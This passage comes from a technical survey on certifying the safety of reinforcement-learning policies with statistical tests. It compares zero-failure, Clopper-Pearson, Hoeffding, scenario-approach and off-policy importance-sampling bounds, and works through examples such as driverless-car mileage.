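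A cleverer analysis of the same data can't get around this. Take one policy that never fails and another that fails slightly more often than p\* allows. Until the second one fails, their records are identical, so any procedure that certifies the first on a clean record also certifies the second with probability of about (1 − p\*)ⁿ. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, use a similar argument for a different guarantee, that a policy eventually reaches its goal with probability 1. In their example, the only way to the goal is a transition of probability ε, and a learner can't certify the policy until it sees that transition. This takes at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε) samples, the same expression as above. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, they prove that no sample size based only on δ and the size of the environment is always enough, though a learner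 that knows a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities can succeed. An operator also can't certify a failure rate of exactly zero by testing alone, because the required n is infinite.

### How often a safe policy fails the test

The rule controls how often unsafe policies pass. Reward depends more on how often good ones fail. Suppose a policy's true failure rate is r times the tolerance, with r below 1. With the smallest permitted number of episodes, it passes with probability

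(1 − r·p\*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−r·ln(1/δ)) = δ^r

The tolerance has dropped out, so the table holds for any small p\*.

| True failure rate | Passes at 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the tolerance | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Half the tolerance | 22% | 10% | 3% |
| A tenth of the tolerance | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| A hundredth of the tolerance | 97% | 95% | 93% |

A policy ten times safer than the operator requires fails the certification test about a quarter of the time at 95 percent confidence and half the time at 99.9 percent. To pass nine times out of ten, it must be about 28 times safer than required at 95 percent confidence and about 66 times safer at 99.9 percent.

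The comparison favors the 99.9 percent test by giving it 2.3 times as many episodes, which most operators can't produce on request. It also puts that test at a disadvantage by ending it at the first failure, which is unnecessary once data are plentiful.

### Tests that allow some failures

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method in 1934. Their upper bound on the failure rate, after k failures in n episodes, is the largest rate at which seeing k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, who certify sets of starting conditions for controllers, use it as their benchmark under the name binomial tail inversion. In symbols, the bound is the largest e that satisfies

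Σ (n choose j) · eʲ · (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≥ δ, summing over j from 0 to k

With k = 0, the sum has one term, (1 − e)ⁿ, and the bound reduces to the zero-failure rule. The next table shows how many episodes a test needs to allow a given number of failures at a tolerance of 0.1 percent, and how often a policy with a true failure rate of 0.01 percent passes. Episode counts after the first row are rounded to the nearest ten.

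| Failures allowed | Episodes at 95% | Ten-times-safer policy passes | Episodes at 99.9% | Ten-times-safer policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 6,905 | 50% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% | 9,230 | 76% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 97% | 11,220 | 90% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 99% | 13,060 | 96% |

For the good policy to pass about nine times out of ten, the operator needs roughly 4,700 episodes at 95 percent confidence and 11,200 at 99.9 percent, or 2.4 times as many.

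With the data fixed at 6,905 episodes, the test allows two failures at 95 percent confidence, one at 99 percent and none at 99.9 percent. The ten-times-safer policy passes 97, 85 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. An operator with just enough data for the 99.9 percent level who chooses it therefore loses the improvement half the time, compared with 3 percent of the time at 95 percent confidence.

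The operator can also respond by choosing a more cautious policy. Suppose the fallback never fails and returns 0.50, while a bold policy returns 0.60 and fails exactly as often as the tolerance permits. The operator may mix them, running the bold policy in some fraction of episodes, and picks the mixture with the highest expected return, counting a failed test as 0.50. With 6,905 test episodes, the expected certification losses are:

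| Failure tolerance | Expected loss at 95% | Expected loss at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 0.1% | 0.080 | 0.095 |

At the 0.1 percent tolerance and 95 percent confidence, the best choice is to run the bold policy in about a third of episodes, and the mixture passes 60 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent confidence, the operator can run it in only one episode out of seven, and the mixture passes just 37 percent of the time. The higher confidence level adds 0.015 to the loss, and the tighter tolerance adds about four times as much. The increase from the higher confidence level is small partly because there was so little left to lose. Of the possible improvement of 0.10, the operator expects to keep 0.020 at 95 percent confidence and 0.005 at 99.9 percent. Keeping 0.020 at 99.9 percent takes about 18,000 episodes, 2.6 times as many as at 95 percent.

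An operator must fix the number of episodes before the test begins. Suppose someone runs 2,995 episodes at 95 percent confidence, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,740 episodes, the number that would have allowed one failure. A policy whose failure rate is exactly at the tolerance passes this procedure 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026), which estimates failure rates of ordinary software, avoids the problem with a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that hold at every sample size at once. The operator can then stop whenever the result is good enough, but the bound is somewhat wider.

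### Why Hoeffding's inequality is the wrong tool

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margins for average costs in the last section, also applies to costs that are only ever 0 or 1. For a policy with no failures, it certifies a tolerance of p\* after ln(1/δ)/(2p\*²) episodes. The tolerance now appears squared:

| Failure tolerance | Zero-failure rule at 95% | Hoeffding at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
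| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, a cost that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which has a variance of 1/4. A failure with a probability of 0.1 percent has a variance of only about 0.001. For a failure-rate limit p\*, the bound therefore requires 1/(2p\*) times as much data as necessary, and this excess grows as the limit falls, when the operator has the least data to spare.

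An operator using a Hoeffding bound at a 0.1 percent tolerance would still need about 350,000 failure-free episodes even at a confidence level of 50 percent. Replacing the bound would save far more episodes than lowering the confidence level, without reducing reliability.

### The scenario approach

The tests so far check an already chosen policy on new episodes. Control engineers often want to choose a design and certify it with the same data. Their main tool for this is the scenario approach, the subject of a 2018 textbook by Marco Campi and Simone Garatti. The design has m adjustable numbers and must satisfy a constraint under every possible disturbance. Since there are infinitely many disturbances, the engineer samples N of them, finds the best design that satisfies the constraint in all N cases, and then asks how often that design will violate the constraint under a new disturbance.

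Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, restate the central result. With confidence 1 − δ, the violation rate is at most p\* if

N ≥ (2/p\*) · ( ln(1/δ) + m )

This is the zero-failure rule with two changes. The factor of 2 comes from simplifying the exact bound. The m is the price of having fitted the design to the data, since a design with more adjustable numbers can satisfy more of the sampled cases by luck. The price is additive, and it makes confidence remarkably cheap. For a design with ten adjustable numbers and a tolerance of 1 percent:

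| Permitted error probability δ | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2,600 |
| 0.1% | 3,382 |
| 1 in a million | 4,764 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 6,606 |

Going from 95 percent confidence to near certainty takes 2.5 times as much data, while going from a tolerance of 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes ten times as much. Users of the method therefore tend to set δ so low that they can ignore it and discuss only the tolerance. This keeps people from confusing the two percentages, but it requires more data. In the plain zero-failure test, where m is zero and there is no factor of 2, a δ of one in a million takes 4.6 times as much data as a δ of 5 percent.

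The formula also requires the constraint to be convex in the adjustable numbers, meaning roughly that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. A neural-network policy doesn't have this property, and it may have millions of adjustable numbers. Researchers get around both problems by applying the method to a small object built on top of the policy. One such object is a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose sign marks where the policy stays safe. Wu and colleagues fit one from sampled transitions alone. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) fits two to the trajectories of a trained policy, one with a strict tolerance and the other with a looser one. It then generates starting states that are safe only according to the looser certificate and trains the policy further on them.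 The extra data improve both the policy and the certificate, and narrow the gap between the two bounds.

Reusing one δ in several places is an easy mistake. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for applying the same confidence parameter at several stages of inference without the division that a union bound requires. There is little reason to skip this division, because the required data grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Splitting a δ of one in a million across a hundred stages adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the bracket in the formula, which means about 19 percent more data for the ten-number design.

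### Failures anywhere in a long episode

Wu and colleagues guarantee only that, from most safe states, the system very probably stays safe at the next step. An engineer can apply this guarantee at each step, but the small risks add up. If a system has a 0.1 percent chance of failing at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once over 1,000 steps. The failure probability allowed per step must therefore be much smaller than the one allowed for the whole episode.

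Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, work out the conversion and what it does to reward. Let an episode have T + 1 steps, and suppose the operator wants at most a fraction p\* of episodes to contain any unsafe step. Many algorithms can only handle limits on averages, so the operator gives them a limit on the average share of unsafe steps instead. Setting this limit at

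p\* / (T + 1)

is enough. The expected number of unsafe steps per episode is then at most p\*, and the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number. For episodes of 101 steps and a tolerance of 5 percent, the policy may be unsafe in about one step out of 2,020.

This per-step limit is often stricter than necessary, because unsafe steps come in clusters. A robot that drives into a forbidden area usually spends several steps there. If each failed episode contains ten unsafe steps, the per-step limit lets only 0.5 percent of episodes fail, when the operator was willing to accept 5 percent. Chen and colleagues bound the resulting loss. The best return under the episode limit exceeds the best return under the per-step limit by at most

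λ · p\* · T / (T + 1)

where λ is the shadow price of the per-step limit. For long episodes this is close to λ·p\*. The loss should vanish as the tolerance approaches zero, unless the shadow price rises fast enough to cancel the effect, and Chen and colleagues point out that it does depend on the tolerance.

They tested this in a simulation where an agent moves to a goal among five obstacles within 20 time steps. They trained policies under both kinds of limit, with a range of penalty weights, and measured each policy's return and share of safe episodes over 500 episodes. Safer policies had lower returns under both formulations, and at equal safety the policies trained on the episode limit generally had higher returns. A second task, with a single large obstacle, 100 time steps and a less flexible type of policy, gave the same ordering. The theoretical bound shrank as safety rose in the first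 task but showed no clear trend in the second, where meeting the limit was harder. These experiments vary the tolerance but not the confidence level, so they measure only the reward lost to p\*.

Converting the per-episode limit to a per-step limit barely changes the amount of test data needed. At 95 percent confidence, showing that no more than one step in 2,020 is unsafe takes about 6,050 steps with no unsafe ones. That is 60 episodes of 101 steps, while the zero-failure rule applied to whole episodes requires 59. Steps within an episode aren't independent, so the step count overstates the sample size, and counting whole episodes is safer.

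### Driverless cars

In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a driverless car would have to be test-driven for 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least this reliable. The underlying report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, as quoted in Smith's (2018) mailing-list post *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and requires all of those miles to be free of failures. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

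This figure comes from applying the zero-failure rule with each mile as an episode. Dividing 3.0 by 1.09 per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. At 99.9 percent confidence, the same formula gives 634 million miles, or about 29 years for the same fleet. Neither distance is practical for a test programme, and the low failure rate adds more to the required mileage than the higher confidence level does.

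Commercial fleets have since made these distances more attainable. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 220.6 million through March. At that pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, its total passed 275 million in July 2026 and will pass 634 million in the spring of 2028.

The mileage alone doesn't certify safety, because the rule applies only to a record with no fatal crash. Waymo's summary combines deaths and serious injuries, and its figures imply three crashes that caused either, regardless of fault, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A single fatal crash among the three would raise the requirement at 95 percent confidence from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The benchmark is also debatable because RAND's rate covers the whole country,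 while Waymo advises against using national averages and compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in the areas it serves.

There are already enough data to judge serious crashes as a category. Three events in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles at 95 percent confidence and 0.05 at 99.9 percent. Both are well below the human benchmark of 0.21, so the choice between these confidence levels does not change the conclusion. Rates of more common crashes can be established in fewer miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Using such figures to judge the fatality rate assumes that fatal crashes fall along with minor ones. That is plausible,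 but a car could in principle avoid most minor crashes and still have a rare, deadly flaw.

Showing that a car is slightly safer than people takes far more driving than ruling out that it is worse. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, notes that under reliability models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, demonstrating an improvement takes billions of miles, because the gap between the two rates is small. A car whose true fatality rate is 20 percent below the human one needs about 6 billion miles for an even chance of passing at 95 percent confidence, and about 22 billion at 99.9 percent. So many fatal crashes occur over these distances that the normal approximation from the last section applies, and raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent takes 3.5 times the data instead of 2.3 times. A higher confidence level therefore adds the least data for policies far inside the tolerance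 and the most for those close to it, which are often the ones with the highest return.

### Ways to cut the cost

In a simulator, an engineer can make failures happen more often and correct for it afterwards. Dietrich and colleagues first search for starting conditions that tend to lead to failure. They then draw a share of their simulations, say 15 percent, from that region and the rest from the normal distribution. Each failure counts with a weight equal to its normal probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. Because 85 percent of the draws are still normal, no weight can exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and this cap makes a finite-sample guarantee possible. With N simulations, the upper bound on the failure rate is

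Z̄ + √( 2·V·ln(2/δ) / N ) + 7·W·ln(2/δ) / ( 3(N − 1) )

where Z̄ and V are the average and variance of the weighted failures and W is the cap on the weights. If the altered sampling makes V small, the last term dominates, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its height within a band, with a million simulations and a δ of one in a million. The bound was 1.38 percent, against 1.43 percent for Clopper-Pearson on ordinary samples. The true rate, estimated from 100 million runs, was about 1.37 percent, so the excess over the truth fell from about 0.06 percentage points to 0.01. Ordinary sampling would give about 1.39 percent at only 95 percent confidence, so better sampling made up for the whole difference between 95 and 99.9999 percent. A failure rate above 1 percent isn't very rare, though, and the method has a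 weakness where failures are rarest, because the engineer has to find some before it helps. If no simulation fails, the last term of the formula remains, and at 95 percent confidence it is about 3.4 times as large as the bound from the zero-failure rule.

Proof is a second route. Ray and Thakkar consider software that must fail at most once in a billion runs. Sampling alone takes about 3 billion clean runs at 95 percent confidence. Now suppose that a program called a solver proves that no failure is possible outside a small region, and that inputs fall into this region with probability w. The engineer then samples only inside the region, where the tolerance is looser by a factor of 1/w:

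n ≈ w · ln(1/δ) / p\*

If the region holds a thousandth of all inputs, 3 million runs are enough, and if it holds a millionth, 3,000 runs are enough. At 99.9 percent confidence, both numbers are 2.3 times as large. Once w is no larger than p\*, the proof alone establishes the limit, so no sampling is needed and the confidence level no longer matters.

Ray and Thakkar built a tool that alternates between proving and sampling, choosing whichever reduces uncertainty more per unit of computing. On a program that classifies server loads, it needed about 520 runs to decide whether the rate of a rare event was above or below a threshold, however close the two were. Ordinary sampling could not decide within 200,000 runs when the gap was 0.05 percentage points or less. The tool's advantage was much less consistent on 126 programs from a public verification benchmark. It gave the tighter interval on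 64 of them and ordinary sampling did on 62, although the tool found the exact rate on 59 programs and sampling on none. The tool's guarantee assumes that the engineer knows how often each input will occur in use.

The tool handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs, which leaves out most learned policies. The same idea works for those policies if a simple rule limits what they can do. Suppose the clinic caps insulin doses so that a severe low is impossible except on days of heavy exercise, which make up a fifth of all days. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of all days include a severe low, the clinic now needs 598 exercise days without one, instead of 2,995 days of any kind. The cap also loses some reward, because it blocks some large doses that would have helped. Whether the clinic benefits overall depends on how often the calculator would have used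 those doses.

The third way to shorten the test is to count evidence gathered before it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post by a researcher who had revisited RAND's problem with colleagues, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions that already support some confidence in it. It is therefore better to ask how much confidence the driving adds. For example, suppose the engineers' earlier evidence justifies a 90 percent probability that the car never causes a fatal crash and a 10 percent probability that its fatal crash rate is just above the human rate. By Bayes' rule, 69 million miles without a fatal crash would reduce the second probability to 5 percent. That distance is a quarter of what RAND's method requires at 95 percent confidence.

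Reducing the probability that the car is unsafe to 0.1 percent takes 432 million miles, over six times as far. Earlier evidence saves the largest share of the miles at modest levels of assurance, because it replaces only the first miles and any further reduction requires more driving. Unlike a confidence level, the resulting percentage is a probability that this particular car is unsafe, and it is only as reliable as the initial 90 percent estimate.

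## Theory for reused data: when higher confidence itself becomes expensive

So far, most of the test episodes have come from the policy under test. Often, though, operators don't want to run that policy before it has a certificate, and they have only episodes logged under the old one. Reusing those episodes makes every certificate harder to get. With some bounds, it also means that the data required no longer grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence then takes 53 times the data instead of two or three times.

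### Weighting old episodes

The weight that the insulin clinic gave each logged day is the probability of that episode under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Importance weighting multiplies the logged return by this number. The environment responds in the same way to both policies, so its part of the two probabilities cancels. What remains is a product over the steps of the episode, with one factor per step:

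π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state)

The average weighted return equals the new policy's true return on average over data sets if the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take. Otherwise, the estimate is too low on average, which still permits a lower bound.

Because the weight is a product, it can become very large. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the return is the share of steps on which the agent takes the better action. The old policy chooses at random and averages 0.5. The new policy takes the better action 90 percent of the time and averages 0.9. Each better action multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each worse action multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A typical logged episode has ten better actions and a weight of 0.00004. An episode with 20 better actions has a weight of about 127,000, but it occurs only about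 once in a million episodes under the old policy.

The weights average 1, so a few rare episodes must account for nearly all of the total weight. Here, episodes with at least 18 good steps supply about 70 percent of the new policy's expected return, but only one in 5,000 logged episodes has that many. A log of 1,000 episodes will probably contain none, and the estimate will then be far too low.

The same thing happens in published examples. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a simulated car whose weighted returns could in principle reach about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 episodes was 316 and the average was 0.191. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), describes a grid world where a single sequence of actions makes up about half of the new policy's episodes and more than half of its expected value.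 The old policy produces that sequence with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, so in practice it will never appear in a log.

Weights this large make Hoeffding's margin useless. In the 20-step example with 100,000 logged episodes, the margin is 493 at 95 percent confidence and 749 at 99.9 percent, even though the return can't exceed 1.

### Clipping the weighted returns

The bound that Thomas and colleagues derived replaces every weighted return above some level c with c. Clipping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the true return. With m episodes, the bound is

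x̄ − √( 2·V·ln(2/δ) / m ) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / ( 3(m − 1) )

where x̄ and V are the average and variance of the clipped values. The range now appears only in the last term, as c, and that term shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m.

The last term contains the logarithm without a square root. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent therefore multiplies that term by 2.06, the same factor as ln(2/δ), while the middle term grows by a factor of 1.44. The last term is the larger of the two when data are scarce. With c = 10 and V = 1, the two terms are equal at about 1,000 episodes for 95 percent confidence and 2,100 for 99.9 percent. With only 200 episodes, the same increase in confidence raises the whole margin from 0.62 to 1.17. An operator who can collect 2.06 times as many episodes can restore the old margin, since both terms depend almost entirely on ln(2/δ)/m.

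The clipping level c also has to change. A large c increases the last term, and a small c removes some of the real return. The next table gives the best lower bound for the 90 percent policy, computed from the true average and variance of the clipped values. The policy's actual return is 0.90.

| Logged episodes | Bound at 95% | Best c | Bound at 99.9% | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 16 | 0.05 | 16 |
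| 100,000 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 10,000 | 0.44 | 1,400 |

The extra confidence lowers the certified reward by 0.03 to 0.06, while reusing old data lowers it by at least 0.4. After a million episodes, the operator can barely show at 95 percent confidence that the new policy matches the old one's 0.5. With 1,000 episodes run under the new policy itself, the Hoeffding bound would be 0.86 at 95 percent confidence and 0.84 at 99.9 percent.

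The operator must choose c on separate data, because choosing it from the same episodes breaks the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the episodes for this, and Thomas's dissertation used a fifth. The table does not account for these held-out episodes.

Clipping is safe for a lower bound but not for an upper bound on a cost, because it reduces the largest weighted costs. For costs between 0 and 1, Thomas recommends weighting 1 minus the cost, finding a lower bound on its average, and subtracting that bound from 1.

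### When only the variance is known

When actions are continuous, as when a robot chooses how much force to apply, the importance weights may have no upper limit because the ratio of two probability densities can be unbounded. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) notes that the weights have fat tails even when both policies are one-dimensional normal distributions, which makes Bernstein-type bounds hard to apply. The paper instead requires only that the weights have finite variance. For two such normal policies, this holds if the new policy's variance is less than twice the old one's.

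Cantelli's inequality then limits how far an estimate X̂ overshoots its expected value:

Pr( X̂ − E[X̂] ≥ w ) ≤ Var[X̂] / ( Var[X̂] + w² )

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for w gives

w = √( (1 − δ)/δ ) · √Var[X̂]

The first factor is 4.4 at 95 percent confidence, 9.9 at 99 percent and 31.6 at 99.9 percent. Since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of episodes, the data needed to keep the margin fixed grows with the square of this factor. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence therefore requires about 53 times as much data, and each further tenfold cut in δ multiplies the requirement by about ten.

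*Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) uses the same factor to bound the quality of search rankings learned from old clicks. In both papers, the factor multiplies a measure of how much the new policy differs from the old one. A smaller δ therefore penalizes change more strongly and keeps the certified policy closer to the old one.

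Raising the confidence level can rule out every policy better than the old one. In the 20-step example, the operator can compute the average squared weight from the two policies, and this number is an upper bound on the variance of the weighted returns. It is 2.19 for a policy that takes the better action 60 percent of the time and about 20,000 for one that takes it 90 percent of the time. Suppose the operator has 10,000 logged episodes and wants to certify that the new policy beats the old one's return of 0.5. Suppose also that the measured return equals the true return. At 95 percent confidence, Cantelli's bound certifies policies that take the better action up to 70 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, the margin is at least 0.316 for every policy, and none passes. The operator then keeps the old policy, whose return is 0.20 lower than that of the best policy certified at 95 percent.

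### Estimators that restore the logarithm

For the plain average, a better proof cannot remove the 1/δ. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) constructs distributions for which Chebyshev's inequality, the two-sided relative of Cantelli's, is nearly exact. Samples from these distributions are almost always zero and very rarely huge, so one unlucky draw can distort the average. With 1,000 samples and a standard deviation of 1, the average in the worst case overshoots the true mean by 0.71 with a probability of about 0.1 percent. For normally distributed data, the overshoot at the same probability is 0.10.

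The cure is to stop using the plain average. The median-of-means estimator splits the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof of why it works. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average lies within two of its standard deviations of the truth with a probability of at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the blocks are, and with k independent blocks the probability of that is at most exp(−k/8). Choosing k = 8·ln(1/δ) makes this δ, and the error is then at most

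σ · √( 32·ln(1/δ) / n )

where σ is the standard deviation of a single sample. One huge value now spoils one block instead of the whole estimate. At 95 percent confidence the formula calls for 24 blocks, and at 99.9 percent for 56.

The constant 32 is so large that Cantelli's margin is narrower below about 99.4 percent confidence. Catoni obtained a constant of 2 with an estimator that smoothly damps extreme values, so that the influence of a sample far from the centre grows only logarithmically with its distance. Even on simple mixtures of two or three normal distributions, Catoni's experiments gave confidence intervals more than 25 percent narrower than those of the plain average.

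The table compares these bounds for the 60 percent policy and 10,000 logged episodes. The policy's largest weight is 38, and the bounds that depend on the variance are computed with the cap of 2.19.

| Bound | Margin at 95% | Margin at 99.9% | Data needed to keep the margin fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.47 | 0.71 | 2.3 times |
| Median of means | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2.3 times |
| Cantelli | 0.065 | 0.47 | 53 times |
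| Catoni | 0.036 | 0.055 | 2.3 times |
| Clipped, c = 10 | 0.032 | 0.051 | 2.1 times |

The policy's true return is 0.6, so it can be proven better than the old one only if the margin is below 0.1. Cantelli's bound is reasonable at 95 percent confidence, and someone comparing methods only at that level could easily choose it, but at 99.9 percent it is about nine times as wide as the clipped bound. With Catoni's estimator and the same variance caps, the best certifiable policy takes the better action 76 percent of the time at 95 percent confidence and 72 percent at 99.9 percent. Raising the confidence level therefore lowers return by 0.04, compared with 0.20 under Cantelli's inequality.

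An accurate estimator isn't enough to provide a certificate. Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, match Catoni's constant of 2 for large samples without knowing the variance. But their error bound is a multiple of σ, so an operator who doesn't know σ can't compute it and compare the result with a limit. Catoni notes that knowing only that the variance is finite isn't enough to compute a valid confidence interval. Estimating the variance from the data brings back the problem of rare huge values. Thomas tried this by combining median-of-means with a variance bound that depends on the range. In his grid-world experiments, the resulting lower bound never rose above zero, which is already a trivial lower bound when returns can't be negative.

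Importance weighting partly avoids this problem because the operator knows both policies. In the 20-step example, the operator can therefore calculate the variance cap exactly. In most real environments, the cap also depends on which states come up. Gupta and colleagues estimate their version of the cap from the logged data, so in practice their guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

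Several estimators build the damping into the weights. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove that ordinary importance weighting must sometimes have large errors, then transform each weight with a power mean. Their later paper, *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (2025), shows that this approach achieves the best possible rate under certain conditions. The transformed estimate is also differentiable, so an algorithm can train a policy on it directly. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) obtains a square-root dependence on ln(2/δ), assuming only that the average squared weighted cost is bounded.

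In most of these methods the amount of damping depends on δ. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) prove in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that, without further assumptions, no single estimator achieves the logarithmic rate at many confidence levels for every distribution with a finite variance. Moving from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence therefore changes the estimate as well as the margin, so one should fix δ before looking at the data. If the variance is known to within a constant factor, one estimator can work at all confidence levels.

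Devroye and colleagues show that no estimator achieves the logarithmic rate once δ falls below roughly e^(−cn), where n is the number of samples and c is a constant. Their proof uses two Laplace distributions, which are sharply peaked and have exponential tails, with means λ apart. Any data set is at least e^(−λn) times as likely under one as under the other. An estimator that is nearly always right about one must therefore be wrong about the other with probability about e^(−λn), which exceeds the permitted failure probability δ when δ is small enough. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) studies what errors are achievable when δ is below this threshold.

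The barrier rarely matters for certificates. Median-of-means works for every δ down to e^(1 − n/2), so 16 samples are enough for 99.9 percent confidence and 44 are enough for a failure probability of one in a billion. With so few weighted episodes, the margin would be too wide to be useful anyway.

Weights with infinite variance are a more practical worry, because the best possible error then shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. If deviations from the mean have a finite average only up to their 1.5th power, the error shrinks like the cube root of ln(1/δ)/n. Halving the margin then takes eight times the data instead of four, but raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent still takes only 2.3 times as much. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) matches this rate in n for logged data of this kind.

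### Approximate tests in the far tail

Exact bounds are wide, so many practitioners prefer approximate ones. Student's t-test relies on the normal approximation, which becomes accurate more slowly in the tails than in the middle of the distribution. For distributions with a bounded fourth moment, Catoni finds that the sample mean of n observations behaves like that of normal data up to a confidence level of about 1 − 1/n, and worse beyond it. With fewer than 1,000 episodes, 99.9 percent confidence is above that level.

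A textbook correction for skewness gives an estimate of this effect. With 1,000 samples from a gamma distribution with shape parameter 2, which has a long upper tail, a 95 percent upper bound on the average fails about 5.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. A 99.9 percent upper bound fails about 0.15 percent of the time, which is 1.5 times the intended rate of 0.1 percent.

Long upper tails make the t-test too cautious when it bounds a return from below and too lax when it bounds a cost from above. Suppose every episode in the 20-step example costs 1 whatever the policy does. The operator weights 1,000 logged costs for the 90 percent policy and applies the t-test. The upper bound falls below the true average of 1 in nearly three quarters of data sets at 95 percent confidence, and in more than half at 99.9 percent. Most data sets miss the episodes with large weights, so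 raising the confidence level helps little, as with the rare, large costs under the normal approximation. The insulin clinic also weighted its costs directly, so it runs the same risk if the new calculator differs a lot from the old one. In the 20-step example, the operator can avoid the error by weighting 1 minus the cost, because every value is then zero and the bound stays at 1.

The bootstrap replaces the normal assumption with resampling. It draws new data sets from the observed one, with replacement, and computes the bound from the spread of their averages. Thomas and colleagues use a refined version, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, with 2,000 resamples. Before BCa's corrections, a 95 percent bound depends on the 100 most extreme resampled averages, while a 99.9 percent bound depends on about two. By chance alone, the number of averages beyond the true 0.1 percent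 point varies by about 70 percent of its expected value. More resamples fix this with little extra computation, but they can't make up for episodes missing from the log, since resampling only repeats recorded episodes.

Some operators divide by the total weight instead of the number of episodes, which limits the effect of large weights but biases the estimate towards the old policy's return. With a single logged episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return the old policy earned. In Thomas's grid world, where the old policy was sometimes better, BCa lower bounds built on such estimates exceeded the new policy's true return far more than 5 percent of the time when data were scarce.

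The main evidence for the approximate methods is a simulation in the 2015 policy-improvement paper. Thomas and colleagues drew between 20 and 2,000 samples from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, computed 95 percent lower bounds, and repeated this 100,000 times. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent with few samples and approached 5 percent as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed around 5 percent. In a rerun with a million trials and sample sizes starting at five, Thomas found BCa's error rate slightly above 5 percent. The dissertation adds that medical researchers rely on BCa even though its guarantee is approximate.

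These results provide little evidence about 99.9 percent confidence. The simulation tested only one confidence level, although 100,000 trials would have produced about 100 errors at 99.9 percent, enough for a useful check. The gamma distribution also produces extreme values less often than importance weights can. It yields a value at least ten times its average about four times in 100 million draws, whereas the largest weighted return in the simulated car data was over 1,600 times the average. The dissertation's tests on actual weighted returns used only 100 trials per setting, and a method with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, or even 1 percent, could easily make no errors in that many.

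The exact clipped bound made no errors in the gamma simulation. By the rule of three, its true error rate at each sample size was below about 0.003 percent, although the nominal level allows 5 percent. On data like these, a nominal 95 percent certificate from the exact method already provides more than 99.9 percent confidence, so raising the nominal level to 99.9 percent only widens the margin.

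## Experiments: what certified policies lose as confidence rises

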